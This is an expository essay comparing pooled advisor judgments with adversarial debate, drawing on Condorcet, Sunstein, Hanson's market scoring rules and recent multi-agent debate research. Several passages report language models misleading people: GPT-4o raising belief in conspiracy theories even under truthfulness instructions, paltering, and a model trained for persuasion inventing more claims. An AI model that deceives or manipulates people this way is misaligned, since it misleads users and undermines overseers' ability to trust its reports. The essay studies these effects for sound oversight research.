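# Pooling independent advisors or having them argue: which catches omissions and which resists a skilled persuader

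## Two ways to combine several advisors

A decision-maker can combine the opinions of several advisors in two broad ways. In *pooling*, each advisor forms a judgment without hearing the others, and a rule combines the judgments. The rule can be a vote, an average, a median, or the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In *adversarial exchange*, the advisors answer and attack each other's arguments before anyone decides. Juries, company boards and intelligence agencies use one method or a mix of the two, and since 2023 engineers have built both into systems in which several AI models work on the same question.

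Suppose a city's transport director must decide whether to close an old road bridge. Closing it would cut off a district for months, so she will do it only if the chance of a serious failure within the year is above 4 percent. To pool her five advisors, she asks each for an estimate in a sealed envelope. The estimates are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 17 percent. If she uses the average, which is 5 percent, she will close the bridge. She will keep it open if she uses the median, which is 2 percent, or takes a vote, because only one of the five advisors puts the risk above her limit. Since the decision depends on the rule, she has good reason to choose the rule before opening the envelopes.

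She could instead ask one advisor to argue for closure and another to argue against it. The first is the one who wrote 17 percent, and he explains that last autumn a diver found that the current had scoured the riverbed away from around one pier. The second replies that the city tipped loose stone around that pier in the spring. The director has now learned a fact that wasn't in any of the envelopes and heard a reply to it, but she has to judge for herself whether loose stone is enough. The other three advisors never spoke, so she didn't learn from the argument that four of the five thought the risk was small.

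The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Group Judgments* (2005), listed three methods: taking the mean or median of independent judgments, deliberating, and betting in what he called information markets. He separated markets from averages because betting rewards people for disclosing what they know. Markets still belong with pooling, because traders learn something about others' beliefs from the price but don't have to answer anyone's arguments. The mathematical case for pooling starts from Condorcet's 1785 theorem on majority votes. The theory of debate is much more recent and rests on the idea that opposition brings out strong arguments.

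With either method, the director may never hear a consideration that would have changed her decision. One of the advisors may also want a particular outcome and be more persuasive than the others. This section compares the methods by how well they guard against these two problems.

### Three procedures that go by the name of debate

The director staged a *judged debate*, in which advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge, who decides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two expert language models debate in this way over a fixed number of rounds. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one advisor argues for one answer unopposed. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so that a judge could not do well just by trusting the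 advisor.

A *mutual-revision debate* has no judge. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives a formal version. Each of N agents first samples an answer y on its own. In every later round, each agent reads all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and revises. After T rounds, the group's answer is the most frequent one, arg max freq(y). If T equals 1, this is a majority vote over independent answers, so any difference between mutual-revision debate and pooling comes from the conversation before the vote.

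*Deliberation* is open discussion in a group whose members have no assigned sides. The philosopher David Estlund finds that most uses of the word have a common core, in which people publicly share opinions, information and arguments about a practical question facing the whole group. He adds that the experiments Sunstein draws on mostly concern small face-to-face groups, a narrower setting than theorists of democracy have in mind.

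Researchers call all three of these debate, or something close to it, and regularly cite evidence about one to support another. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) attributes part of the confusion to the history of the term "multi-agent debate", which first referred to a proposal for supervising AI systems with the help of a judge and later spread to models that exchange reasoning to improve their own answers. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Of the 151 designs in those studies, 52.3 percent left the decision to the group and 39.1 percent to a judge. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, could not always tell whether different papers meant the same thing by "consensus" and by "majority vote".

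Judged debate and round-robin discussion are easily confused. Liang and colleagues, as quoted by Motger and colleagues, describe their 2023 system as one in which agents argue tit for tat and a judge manages the debate to obtain the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes judged debate from round-robin discussion with majority voting, but cites the same system as an example of round-robin discussion.

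The form of the exchange can change the result a good deal. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard judged debate with a procedure in which the models had no fixed positions to defend. They had to find where they disagreed, examine the evidence for the conflicting claims, and either agree or identify the point their disagreement depended on. Non-expert models then judged correctly 62.1 percent of the time, against 49.2 percent after the standard debate. Neither figure measures how well exchange works in general. A single system can also combine exchange with pooling. Motger and colleagues describe one called Auto-Arena, in which a committee of judges follows a debate and then decides the outcome by majority vote.

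### Facts that somebody holds and facts that nobody has

An *omitted consideration* is a fact or argument that would change the decision but does not reach the person who makes it. The diver's finding is one kind. An advisor knew about it and his estimate of 17 percent reflected it, but taking the median discarded it. The average was higher because of it, but the director could not have known from a higher number to ask about the riverbed.

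Now suppose the bridge's original drawings, kept in an archive, show that its foundations are shallower than everyone assumes, and none of the five advisors has looked at them. No rule for combining their judgments can recover a fact that none of the judgments reflects. An advocate for closure who feels he is losing has a motive to search the archive, if he has the time and access. But that motive depends on the fact helping his side, so a fact that helped neither side would remain undiscovered.

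The distinction limits what a well-known type of experiment, the *hidden profile*, can show. The experimenter divides the relevant facts among the members of a group so that they can identify the best option only by combining their facts. This tests whether a group brings out what its members already know. It cannot show whether a method would lead anyone to look for new facts, because the experimenter has already supplied all the relevant ones.

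Sunstein's main example of failed deliberation contains both sorts of omission. In its 2004 review of the CIA's belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the US Senate's intelligence committee faulted the agency for exploring few alternatives, which is a failure to look, and for not using information that its own employees held. Sunstein reads the second failure as the committee's chief complaint. The committee also found that the agency had formal methods for challenging its assumptions, such as "red teams" and devil's advocacy, but had not used them. The case is therefore evidence against unstructured deliberation among people who share a strong presumption. Because the agency didn't appoint an opponent, we can't tell from this case whether one would have changed the estimate.

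### Whom a persuader works on

A *persuader* is an advisor who wants a particular decision and is better than the others at winning people over. Suppose one of the director's five advisors has an interest in a haulage firm whose lorries cross the bridge every day, so he wants the bridge open. The obvious course is for him to persuade the director herself. Sealed envelopes largely prevent this, because he can submit only one slip of paper. An argument lets him make his case aloud and depends on somebody else to answer him.

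The persuader can also telephone the other four advisors before they write anything down. Five envelopes still arrive, and they still look like five separate opinions. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures how far conversation can merge a group by the effective number of independent voters, which for three agents is 3 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. Three language models counted for only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they went through rounds of reflection instead. A director who saw only the final agreement would greatly overestimate how much independent support it had.

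Finally, the persuader can slant a source that all the advisors read. If he influences the inspection summary that all five rely on, he does not need to speak to any of them. Sealing the envelopes does not prevent this, because all five judgments rest on the same slanted summary. An opponent who has read only that summary does not help either.

### Falsehood and selected truth

Persuaders win by saying false things or by choosing among true ones. The second method is called *paltering*, the active use of truthful statements to mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) treats it as a form of deception distinct from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which is passive. The haulier's friend palters if he truthfully tells the director that the bridge has carried traffic for seventy years and that last month's inspection found no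 cracks in the deck, but doesn't mention the riverbed.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how persuasive a language model remains when told to be accurate. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with GPT-4o, and rated it again. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory without restriction. It still rose by 4.55 points when the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, although the share of plainly false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent.

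Part of that drop occurred because the model sometimes didn't argue for the theory, not because true arguments are weaker. In about 15 percent of the restricted conversations it made no case for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its unrestricted effect. Some false claims remained, so the selective use of true ones cannot account for all of that effect, but belief also rose by 5.12 points in the quarter of restricted conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues conclude that the truth of individual claims is only a weak guide to the truth of the conclusion, and that fact-checkers, who check one claim at a time, have nothing to flag.

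A theoretical model supports this. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) studies the tobacco industry's methods by modelling a propagandist who tries to mislead the public about a scientific question. It found that fraud is unnecessary, riskier than other methods and often less effective. Paying for slanted research worked, but sharing only the favourable results of genuine research often worked better.

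Still, pure selection seems uncommon. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which covers both human and AI persuaders, 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading but true statements without any outright falsehood. That count is rough because the raters agreed poorly on which statements were misleading. Training can also make a persuader invent more. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained a model to play the prosecutor in historical London trials, giving it a fixed set of evidence and rewarding it for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. When the juror began sceptical, training raised the model's invented claims from about one per case to more than six.

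Anyone with access to the record can catch a persuader who lies by checking his claim against it, even if they know nothing else about the bridge. Checking doesn't help against a persuader who says only true things, so someone has to supply what he left out. A method therefore resists this persuader to the extent that it brings out omitted considerations, which is harder when he is working to keep them hidden. In experiments with human consultants, judges who missed relevant evidence were also misled. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured that evidence.

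An opponent may supply the missing fact if he knows it or can find it. Pooling can also help, even if nobody states the fact. If four of the five advisors had read the diver's report, the median would have reflected it, however well the fifth man talked.

### What reaches the decision-maker

The procedures differ in what they put in front of the person who has to act.

| Procedure | Who hears the arguments | What the decision-maker receives |
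|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Nobody | A number or a verdict |
| Judged debate | The judge | Two opposed cases, with replies |
| Consultancy | The judge | One case, with no reply |
| Mutual-revision debate | The other advisors | A count of revised answers |
| Deliberation | The whole group | Usually an agreed view, sometimes with reasons |

The director can act on a pooled number without understanding bridges, but she cannot question it. If the advisors give her reasons, she can question those, though their value depends on how well she evaluates them. Elasky and colleagues tested this by having stronger models propose solutions to programming and logic problems and weaker models judge whether they were right. Adding a critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings of models. In the other two it made no difference, and the judges did markedly less checking with a critic present. They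 summarised the criticism as testimony when they should have verified it. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong, and five pairings are too few to tell whether this or the reduced checking explains the lack of improvement.

Mutual-revision debate fits awkwardly in the table because its advisors hear each other's arguments but the decision-maker receives only the tally. A persuader among the advisors can therefore try to sway the others without the decision-maker being able to see it.

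## The case for pooling independent judgments

If the director's advisors submit their judgments in sealed envelopes, they can't change one another's minds before she hears from them. Those who favour pooling say that she also gets a more accurate answer, because separate judgments combined by a simple rule usually beat the typical advisor and often beat what the same advisors would have agreed on after talking. The Marquis de Condorcet made the argument for votes, and the scientist Francis Galton gave the best-known example of an average. Friedrich Hayek developed a theory of prices, and the economist Robin Hanson designed a market that works even with few traders. Sunstein argued against the usual alternative, open discussion.

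### Majority votes

Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one right and one wrong. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) restates it, makes two assumptions. Every member has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than ½. The members are also right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the chance that another is. If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows without limit. (The theorem counts only groups of odd size, which cannot tie.)

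If an odd number n of independent advisors are each right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k advisors who are right. If three advisors are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With five such advisors, the probabilities that exactly five, four and three are right are 0.078, 0.259 and 0.346, so the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time.

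| Each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | about 98% |
| 51% of the time | 51.5% | 51.9% | about 58% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | about 2% |

By the same theorem, the five advisors in the bottom row, who are each right 40 percent of the time, do worse together than any of them would alone, and adding more advisors makes the vote worse still. The director should therefore take a vote only if she has reason, from something other than the envelopes, to think that her advisors are better than a coin toss on this sort of question.

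The members don't all have to be equally accurate. Sunstein gives the example of a group in which 45 percent of the people are right 40 percent of the time and the other 55 percent are right 65 percent of the time. Their average accuracy is just under 54 percent, but a large enough group of this kind will almost always choose correctly.

Independence is harder to secure, because advisors who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading report. One solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to hold the shared circumstances fixed. Once we know what the report contains and whether it is misleading, one advisor's error doesn't help us predict another's. But the theorem then requires each advisor to be right more often than not in every circumstance, even when the report is misleading, and that is rarely plausible.

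An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the inspection summary is sound for four out of five bridges, and each advisor judges those bridges correctly 70 percent of the time. For the rest, the summary is misleading, and each advisor is right only 30 percent of the time. Overall, each advisor is right 62 percent of the time. A majority of five is right 70.2 percent of the time, close to the 71.7 percent that full independence would give. But a majority of a thousand is right only 80 percent of the time, and adding advisors won't raise that figure, because a large group is almost certain to be wrong about every bridge with a misleading summary.

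The encyclopedia therefore accepts that larger groups are more reliable, provided that advisors do well at least as often as they do badly to the same degree, but it rejects the idea that a huge group is infallible. The first claim is enough for a director with only five advisors.

### Averages

The average of many people's guesses at a quantity can be close to the true value. Galton studied a competition at an English country fair in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Sunstein reports that the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. In another of his examples, 56 students guessed the number of beans in a jar that held 850. Their average was 871, and only one student's guess was closer.

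Sunstein explains these results with Condorcet's theorem, by treating an estimate as a long series of choices between two numbers. Simple algebra gives a more direct explanation. Call the truth t, the guesses x₁ to xₙ, and their average m. Each guess misses the truth by

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t).

Square both sides and average over all the guesses. The product of the two terms on the right disappears, because the distances of the guesses from their own average add up to zero. What remains is

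average of (xᵢ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − m)² + (m − t)².

The first term on the right is the variance of the guesses, which measures how widely they are spread. The squared error of the average therefore equals the average squared error minus the variance.

If the truth is 50 and the guesses are 40, 50 and 66, the squared errors are 100, 0 and 256, and their average is 118.67. The average guess is 52. The guesses lie 12, 2 and 14 away from it, so their variance is (144 + 4 + 196)/3 = 114.67. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 4, the squared error of the average guess. The average is close to the truth because the two wrong guesses missed in opposite directions and their errors largely cancelled out.

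This identity holds for any set of guesses, independent or not. Independence matters because it tends to keep the guesses spread around the truth. If the three guesses had been 60, 62 and 64, the average squared error would have been 146.67 and the variance only 2.67, so averaging would have removed almost none of the error.

The identity also shows why agreement can mislead. Suppose the three advisors who guessed 40, 50 and 66 talk until they all say 52. Their average squared error falls from 118.67 to 4, and two of the three are much closer to the truth. But the group's answer is still 52, as it was before they talked. Sunstein reports that discussion usually narrows the range of opinion and makes people more confident, even when it doesn't make them more accurate. A decision-maker who sees five confident advisors agreeing may think discussion has improved their answer when it has only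 removed their disagreement.

Although the identity always holds, an average can be less accurate than most of the estimates in it, and less accurate than their median. The bridge estimates of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 17 percent have a variance of 36.4, so the squared error of their average is 36.4 lower than the advisors' average squared error, whatever the true risk is. Yet if the true risk is 2 percent, four of the five advisors and the median are closer to it than the average, which is 5 percent. The fifth advisor's large error accounts for nearly all of the average squared error, which makes that figure easy to beat.

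Averaging also doesn't help when people have no idea of the answer. Sunstein asked some of his law school colleagues for the weight of a space shuttle's fuel, which is about four million pounds. The median answer was 200,000 pounds, and one extreme guess pulled the mean up to almost 56 million. A misleading hint given to everyone can also bias the average. If an experimenter mentions that many jars hold 500 beans, guesses about a jar of 800 will tend to be too low, and so will their average.

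### Prices

Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge a society needs is scattered among many people, and that prices bring it together better than a central planner could. Sunstein (2006), in *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)*, used this idea to argue against relying on discussion. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had described an ideal discussion in which everyone is sincere, has an equal say and yields only to the better argument. Sunstein replied that even sincere and rational people may keep what they know to themselves.

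Part of his explanation is about incentives. An advisor who raises an awkward fact in a meeting may annoy colleagues, and he gets only a small share of the benefit if the decision improves. In a prediction market he can trade on the fact, usually anonymously, and keep the profit.

An ordinary market would not work well for the director, however, because a trader needs somebody to trade with, as Hanson (2003) points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. If one advisor knows about the riverbed and the other four know that they don't, the four have no reason to bet against him, and the price never reflects his knowledge. More generally, people who care only about money shouldn't want to bet against each other once they have insured themselves against their risks, because one can win only what another loses.

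Hanson solved this with a *market scoring rule*, in which a sponsor pays for the information. It builds on an older way of paying a single forecaster. The forecaster states a probability, and after the event he is paid according to the probability he gave to what happened. In the logarithmic version, the payment is a + b ln r, where r is that probability, a is a constant, and b sets how much money is at stake.

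Under this formula, a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting exactly what he believes. Suppose he believes that an event has probability p and reports r. Apart from a constant, he expects to receive b[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]. This is largest where its slope is zero, so p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is true only when r = p.

To turn the device into a market, Hanson lets anyone replace the current report with a new one. The newcomer collects the payment for his own report but must pay what is due on the report he replaced. His net payment is b ln(new/old), where "new" and "old" are the probabilities that the two reports gave to what happened. He can't change the old report, so it doesn't affect which new report is best for him, and he still expects to earn the most by reporting what he believes.

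Suppose the director opens such a market on whether the bridge will fail within the year, with b set at £100 and a starting probability of 2 percent. The advisor who has read the diver's report believes the true probability is 17 percent. The table shows his expected payoff, given that belief, for three probabilities he could report.

| He moves the price to | If the bridge fails | If it stands | What he expects on average |
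|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +£91.60 | −£3.10 | +£13.00 |
| 17% | +£214.00 | −£16.60 | +£22.60 |
| 40% | +£299.60 | −£49.10 | +£10.20 |

He forgoes profit if he understates his belief, takes on a bad bet if he exaggerates it, and earns nothing if he says nothing. He must deposit £16.60 in advance because that is the most he can lose by reporting 17 percent.

The second advisor knows about the loose stone and thinks the risk is 6 percent, so she moves the price from 17 to 6. If the bridge stands she gains £12.40, and if it fails she loses £104.10. By her estimate, her expected gain is about £5.50. Neither advisor had to find someone to bet against, and each had a reason to act on what they knew. The price stops moving when nobody thinks it is still worth changing.

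The sponsor's cost depends only on where the price starts and ends, however many trades happen in between. If the bridge fails, the director pays the two advisors £109.90 between them, the same as she would have paid one advisor who moved the price straight from 2 to 6 percent. If she closes the bridge, nobody will find out whether it would have failed, so she needs bets on failure *given that it stays open*, which neither win nor lose if she closes it. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that under the logarithmic rule, these bets don't change the market's estimate of whether the bridge will stay open, and that no other rule of this type has that property when there are at least three possible outcomes.

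The director still has to choose b. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests setting b by how important the question is, because a larger b pays people to put more effort into finding things out. It adds that a sponsor might lower b once a key fact is public, since she now gets that information free.

Hanson's design also deals with a problem that averaging cannot solve. Hanson notes that quite different information can lead to the same probability. Suppose everyone starts at 2 percent and two advisors each arrive at 10 percent. The combined figure should be 10 percent if both have read the same report, but about 38 percent if each has found a separate piece of evidence of equal strength. An average gives 10 percent in both cases. In a market, the second advisor sees that the price has already reached 10 percent and can push it higher if he thinks his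 evidence is new.

The argument for honesty assumes that a trader cares only about his winnings from the market and is indifferent to risk. The haulier's friend has other interests and might gladly lose £50 to keep the bridge open.

### How well averages and markets have forecast

J. Scott Armstrong, a specialist in forecasting, reviewed thirty comparisons between experts' averaged forecasts and their individual ones, on subjects such as company earnings, cattle prices, housing starts and the survival of patients. According to Sunstein, the averages had 12.5 percent less error. That gain is modest, but it comes from many kinds of question and takes little more than asking extra people. Armstrong concluded that organisations should stop looking for the best expert and combine forecasts from several.

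Markets have a more striking record, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run since 1988, let people bet small sums on American elections. Hanson reports that their prices were closer to the result of presidential elections than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Those comparisons came from no more than four elections, so they are far from independent. A June poll also measures how people would vote in June, while the traders were predicting the November result. The fairest comparison is with the final polls. Over the four elections from 1988 to 2000, Sunstein gives the market an average error of 1.5 percentage points in the final week, against 2.1 for the final Gallup polls.

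In 2004, a forecast that combined 268 polls, ten statistical models, three surveys of experts and prices from the Iowa market was more accurate than the market alone. It predicted that George W. Bush would win 51.5 percent of the two-party vote, and he won 51.56 percent. The Iowa market's forecast on the eve of the election was 50.45 percent. One election can't show that the wider pool is generally better, but the result suggests that a market price doesn't always reflect all the information in polls and models.

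Hewlett-Packard also tried a market, in which staff from different departments traded on future printer sales. The prices were more accurate than the official forecast six times out of eight. Hanson adds that the official forecasters made their predictions later and had seen the market prices, which makes the result more impressive, although eight trials are very few.

These markets can be accurate if a well-informed minority is willing to bet heavily. According to Sunstein, about 85 percent of the Iowa traders were not especially shrewd, and they bought at prices others had set and held on. The other 15 percent traded often and set the prices. Condorcet's reasoning about votes doesn't explain this success, because a vote counts everyone equally and needs the average voter to be competent.

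The most recent of these results comes from the 2004 election, so none of them concerns language models. But the identity for averages applies to any forecaster, including an AI model. If the models in a pool all make nearly the same guess, there is almost no variance to subtract, and averaging them gains almost nothing over asking one.

### Sunstein's charges against discussion

Most institutions hold a meeting rather than average judgments or bet. Sunstein reviewed decades of experiments on questions with known answers and found that groups that talk do about as well as their average member or slightly better, but usually not as well as their best. In a 1938 study of 1,200 people, individuals answered 62 percent of true-or-false questions correctly, and groups answered 66 percent correctly after discussion. Groups moved towards the majority's answer 79 percent of the time when most members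 began with the right answer, and 56 percent of the time when most began with the wrong one.

Sunstein makes four criticisms of open discussion. One is that it amplifies errors the members already share. Juries exposed to misleading publicity before a trial tend to become more biased than their individual members were. Groups are also more likely than individuals to keep putting money into a failing project. Someone who sees most colleagues make the same mistake has some reason to think they are right. But discussion slightly reduces hindsight bias, and it corrects people who assume that everyone shares their tastes. His evidence is strongest where the error is common before discussion begins.

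Another criticism concerns *cascades*, in which people follow earlier speakers and keep their own information to themselves. In a well-known experiment, one urn held two white balls and one dark, and a second held two dark and one white. The experimenter secretly chose one of the urns. Participants took turns drawing a ball from it in private and then announcing which urn they thought it was. A single ball matches the chosen urn's majority color two times out of three.

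In one round, the first two participants drew balls that pointed to the wrong urn, and they announced that urn. The next four all drew balls that pointed to the right urn but announced the wrong one too. The third participant reasoned correctly, because she had two signals for the wrong urn and one for the right one, which made the wrong urn twice as likely. But because she repeated the earlier answer, nobody after her learned what she had drawn. Cascades formed in more than 71 percent of the rounds.

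A sealed vote on the same six draws would have gone four to two for the right urn. Hanson's market would also have favored the right urn, although its traders also act in turn and see what others have done. If each trader had moved the price honestly, the probability of the wrong urn would have risen from 50 percent to 67 and then 80, then fallen to 67, 50, 33 and finally 20. The third participant could have lowered the price without rejecting the earlier answer outright, and the others would have been able to infer her draw from the change.

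Incentives made a large difference in later versions of the experiment. When participants earned 75 cents for agreeing with the majority and only 25 for being right, cascades formed in almost every round. When they earned money only if the majority was right, 92 percent of their announcements matched their draws. Cascades therefore depend partly on what people are rewarded for, and a decision-maker can change the rewards without giving up discussion.

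Groups also neglect facts that only one member holds. In a hidden-profile experiment, groups of four chose among three election candidates, one of whom was clearly the best. When each member had about two thirds of the information on every candidate, support for the best one rose from 67 to 85 percent during discussion. In another version, all members shared only a third of the information, and that third favoured the two worse candidates. Fewer than 25 percent preferred the best candidate before discussion, and even fewer did afterwards.

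This is strong evidence that a meeting can fail to bring out what its members know, but it gives little support to voting, because a sealed ballot before the discussion would also have chosen the wrong candidate. The experiment shows only that the discussion did not improve on the members' individual judgments, as Sunstein thinks it should have.

The last charge is *polarisation*. After talking, the members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. If they rate the chance of a terrorist attack on a scale from 0 to 8, a group with a median of 6 will usually move to 7, and one with a median of 3 will usually move to 2. Sunstein thinks this happens mainly because a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, so each member hears some new arguments for it and few against it. Whether this does harm depends on whether the group was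 leaning towards the truth.

Some of Sunstein's evidence favours discussion. In two experiments by the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan, groups did better than individuals at working out what was in an urn and at setting interest rates in a simulated economy. On the urn problem, groups averaged 86.8 out of 100 and individuals 83.7. The abilities of the average, median or best member did not account for the groups' results, so the discussion had added something. Groups also do well when one member can demonstrate that an answer is right. The case for pooling is therefore strongest for estimates and forecasts, where nobody can prove the answer during the discussion.

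### Whether the charges apply to assigned sides

Sunstein's criticisms concern open discussion, in which people arrive with opinions, hear what the others think and care how they will look. In a judged debate, each advocate has an assigned side before either speaks. An advocate for closing the bridge doesn't give up when he hears the case for keeping it open, so a cascade can't start between the two advocates. The arguments also can't all lean one way, because each side has a speaker.

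Evidence from deliberative polls supports the point about balance. For these polls, the political scientist James Fishkin gives a varied group of citizens written arguments for both sides and has them talk with a moderator present. He found no general tendency to polarise. Sunstein thinks the balanced materials are probably the main reason, although the moderator and the absence of a group verdict may also have helped. He also warns that the polls show that people changed their minds, but not that they moved towards the truth.

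Assigned roles can also help groups consider facts they would otherwise neglect. In a murder-mystery experiment, each member of a group of three received extra information about one suspect. Groups paid much more attention to facts only one member knew if the experimenter had announced at the start which member was the expert on which suspect. Advocates have another reason to share such facts, because they want to win. But Sunstein notes that assigning roles has not had a very large effect overall. An advocate may also have good reason to hide a fact only he knows if it would help the other side.

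The reply is weakest against the charge of amplified error. If the judge and both advocates share a mistaken assumption, an advocate has reason to question it only if doing so helps his case. And when the judge is a jury, the jurors discuss the case openly among themselves after the lawyers finish. Sunstein cites research in which groups were more susceptible than individuals to spurious arguments from lawyers. Having a committee act as judge can therefore bring back the problem that assigning sides was meant to avoid.

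Sunstein considered having groups appoint a *devil's advocate*, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the group is inclined to do. He thought the evidence for this was inconclusive, and found that sincere dissent improves a group's decisions much more. Colleagues discount objections they know are insincere. A devil's advocate also has little reason to persist when the group answers back, because he has done his duty once he has raised his objections. A debater who is rewarded for winning has a reason to persist, but the judge may still discount his arguments because somebody else chose his side.

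## The case for making advisors argue against each other

Sunstein cites research in which sincere dissent helped groups more than a devil's advocate did. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that people don't understand their own opinions until they have heard from someone who disagrees. Three later arguments, from economists and computer scientists, assume much less about the opponents, who can be insincere and selfish as long as they want to win.

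### Hearing the other side from people who believe it

Mill thought that in morals, politics and everyday affairs, three quarters of the case for a disputed opinion consists of answers to the case against it. Someone who has never heard the objections therefore lacks most of the reasons for his belief, even if he is right. Mill wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," and thought such a person should suspend judgment.

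The transport director is in this position after she opens the five envelopes. The median estimate, 2 percent, may be very good, but she can't explain why the advisor who wrote 17 percent is wrong, so in Mill's terms she is relying on authority.

Mill thought people should hear objections from those who believe them, because only they will present the arguments at their most persuasive. Hearing the objections from one's own teachers, along with refutations, wasn't enough. The director would fall short if she saved time by asking the advisor who wants the bridge open to summarise the case for closing it. Mill did accept a skilful devil's advocate where no real opponent exists.

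He also considered the suggestion that ordinary people could leave objections to specialists. He replied that nobody can answer an objection until somebody states it, and that the objector needs a chance to show that the answer is unsatisfactory. This is a reason for allowing several rounds of argument. When one advisor mentions the loose stone around the pier, the other must be able to reply that stone of that size washes away in a flood.

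Mill even saw some value in bias. He believed that conflicting opinions usually each contain part of the truth, and that people who mistake their part for the whole work hardest to make others notice it.

Mill acknowledged that his argument doesn't apply to mathematics, where all the argument is on one side and a student loses nothing by never meeting an opponent. He also complained that the formal disputations of medieval schools took their premises from authority. Two advocates who both trust the same slanted summary have the same problem. Mill's claim is mainly about understanding, so it doesn't follow that a director who has heard both sides will choose correctly more often than one who uses the median.

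### When self-interest brings out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can prove facts to a decision-maker or withhold them, but can't invent any.

In an invented example, the director starts from a risk of 3 percent, the usual figure for bridges of this age, and four facts would change that estimate.

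| Fact | Effect on the risk | Who wants her to know it |
|---|---|---|
| The river has scoured the bed around a pier | Triples it | The advocate for closing |
| Lorries have become heavier | Doubles it | The advocate for closing |
| The city has tipped stone around the piers | Halves it | The advocate for staying open |
| Engineers have strengthened the deck | Cuts it by a third | The advocate for staying open |

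With all four facts the risk is 3 × 3 × 2 × ½ × ⅔ = 6 percent, so she should close the bridge. But this director is naive, meaning she works out the risk from the facts she is shown and doesn't consider that an advisor might be withholding others. If her only advisor is the haulier's friend, he proves only the last two facts, so she puts the risk at 1 percent and keeps the bridge open. If her only advisor wants the bridge closed, he proves only the first two, so she closes it but puts the risk at 18 percent, three times the correct figure.

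If she hears both advisors, she learns all four facts. One wants her figure as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible, so whichever way a fact moves the figure, one of them gains by proving it. She doesn't need to know in advance which facts exist or what either man wants. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the general condition that, whatever the truth is, at least one of the parties must want it known.

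Milgrom and Roberts also found that a shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may not need an opponent. If she knows that somebody has surveyed the riverbed and that her only advisor wants the bridge open, she can assume the worst if he doesn't mention the survey. An advisor whose survey found only moderate damage would then rather show it to her than let her imagine something worse. But this works only if she knows the survey exists. When she has never thought of the missing fact, she can't read anything into his silence, and an opponent can help by raising it.

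Their result requires facts that somebody can prove. *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on evidence in games, describes the usual assumption that the advisor has evidence for any true fact, which it calls "complete provability". A survey can prove that the riverbed has eroded, but it would be much harder to prove that the firm that placed the stone does careless work. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can always choose correctly by relying on two well-informed opponents if misreporting is too burdensome to be worthwhile. If the burden is small, a naive director may hear two contradictory accounts and have no way to choose between them.

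The parties' interests must also be opposed, which is a stronger condition than rivalry. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate the difference with two drug companies. Each company's drug works well for one patient in five. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug works well for them or tell them nothing. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them.

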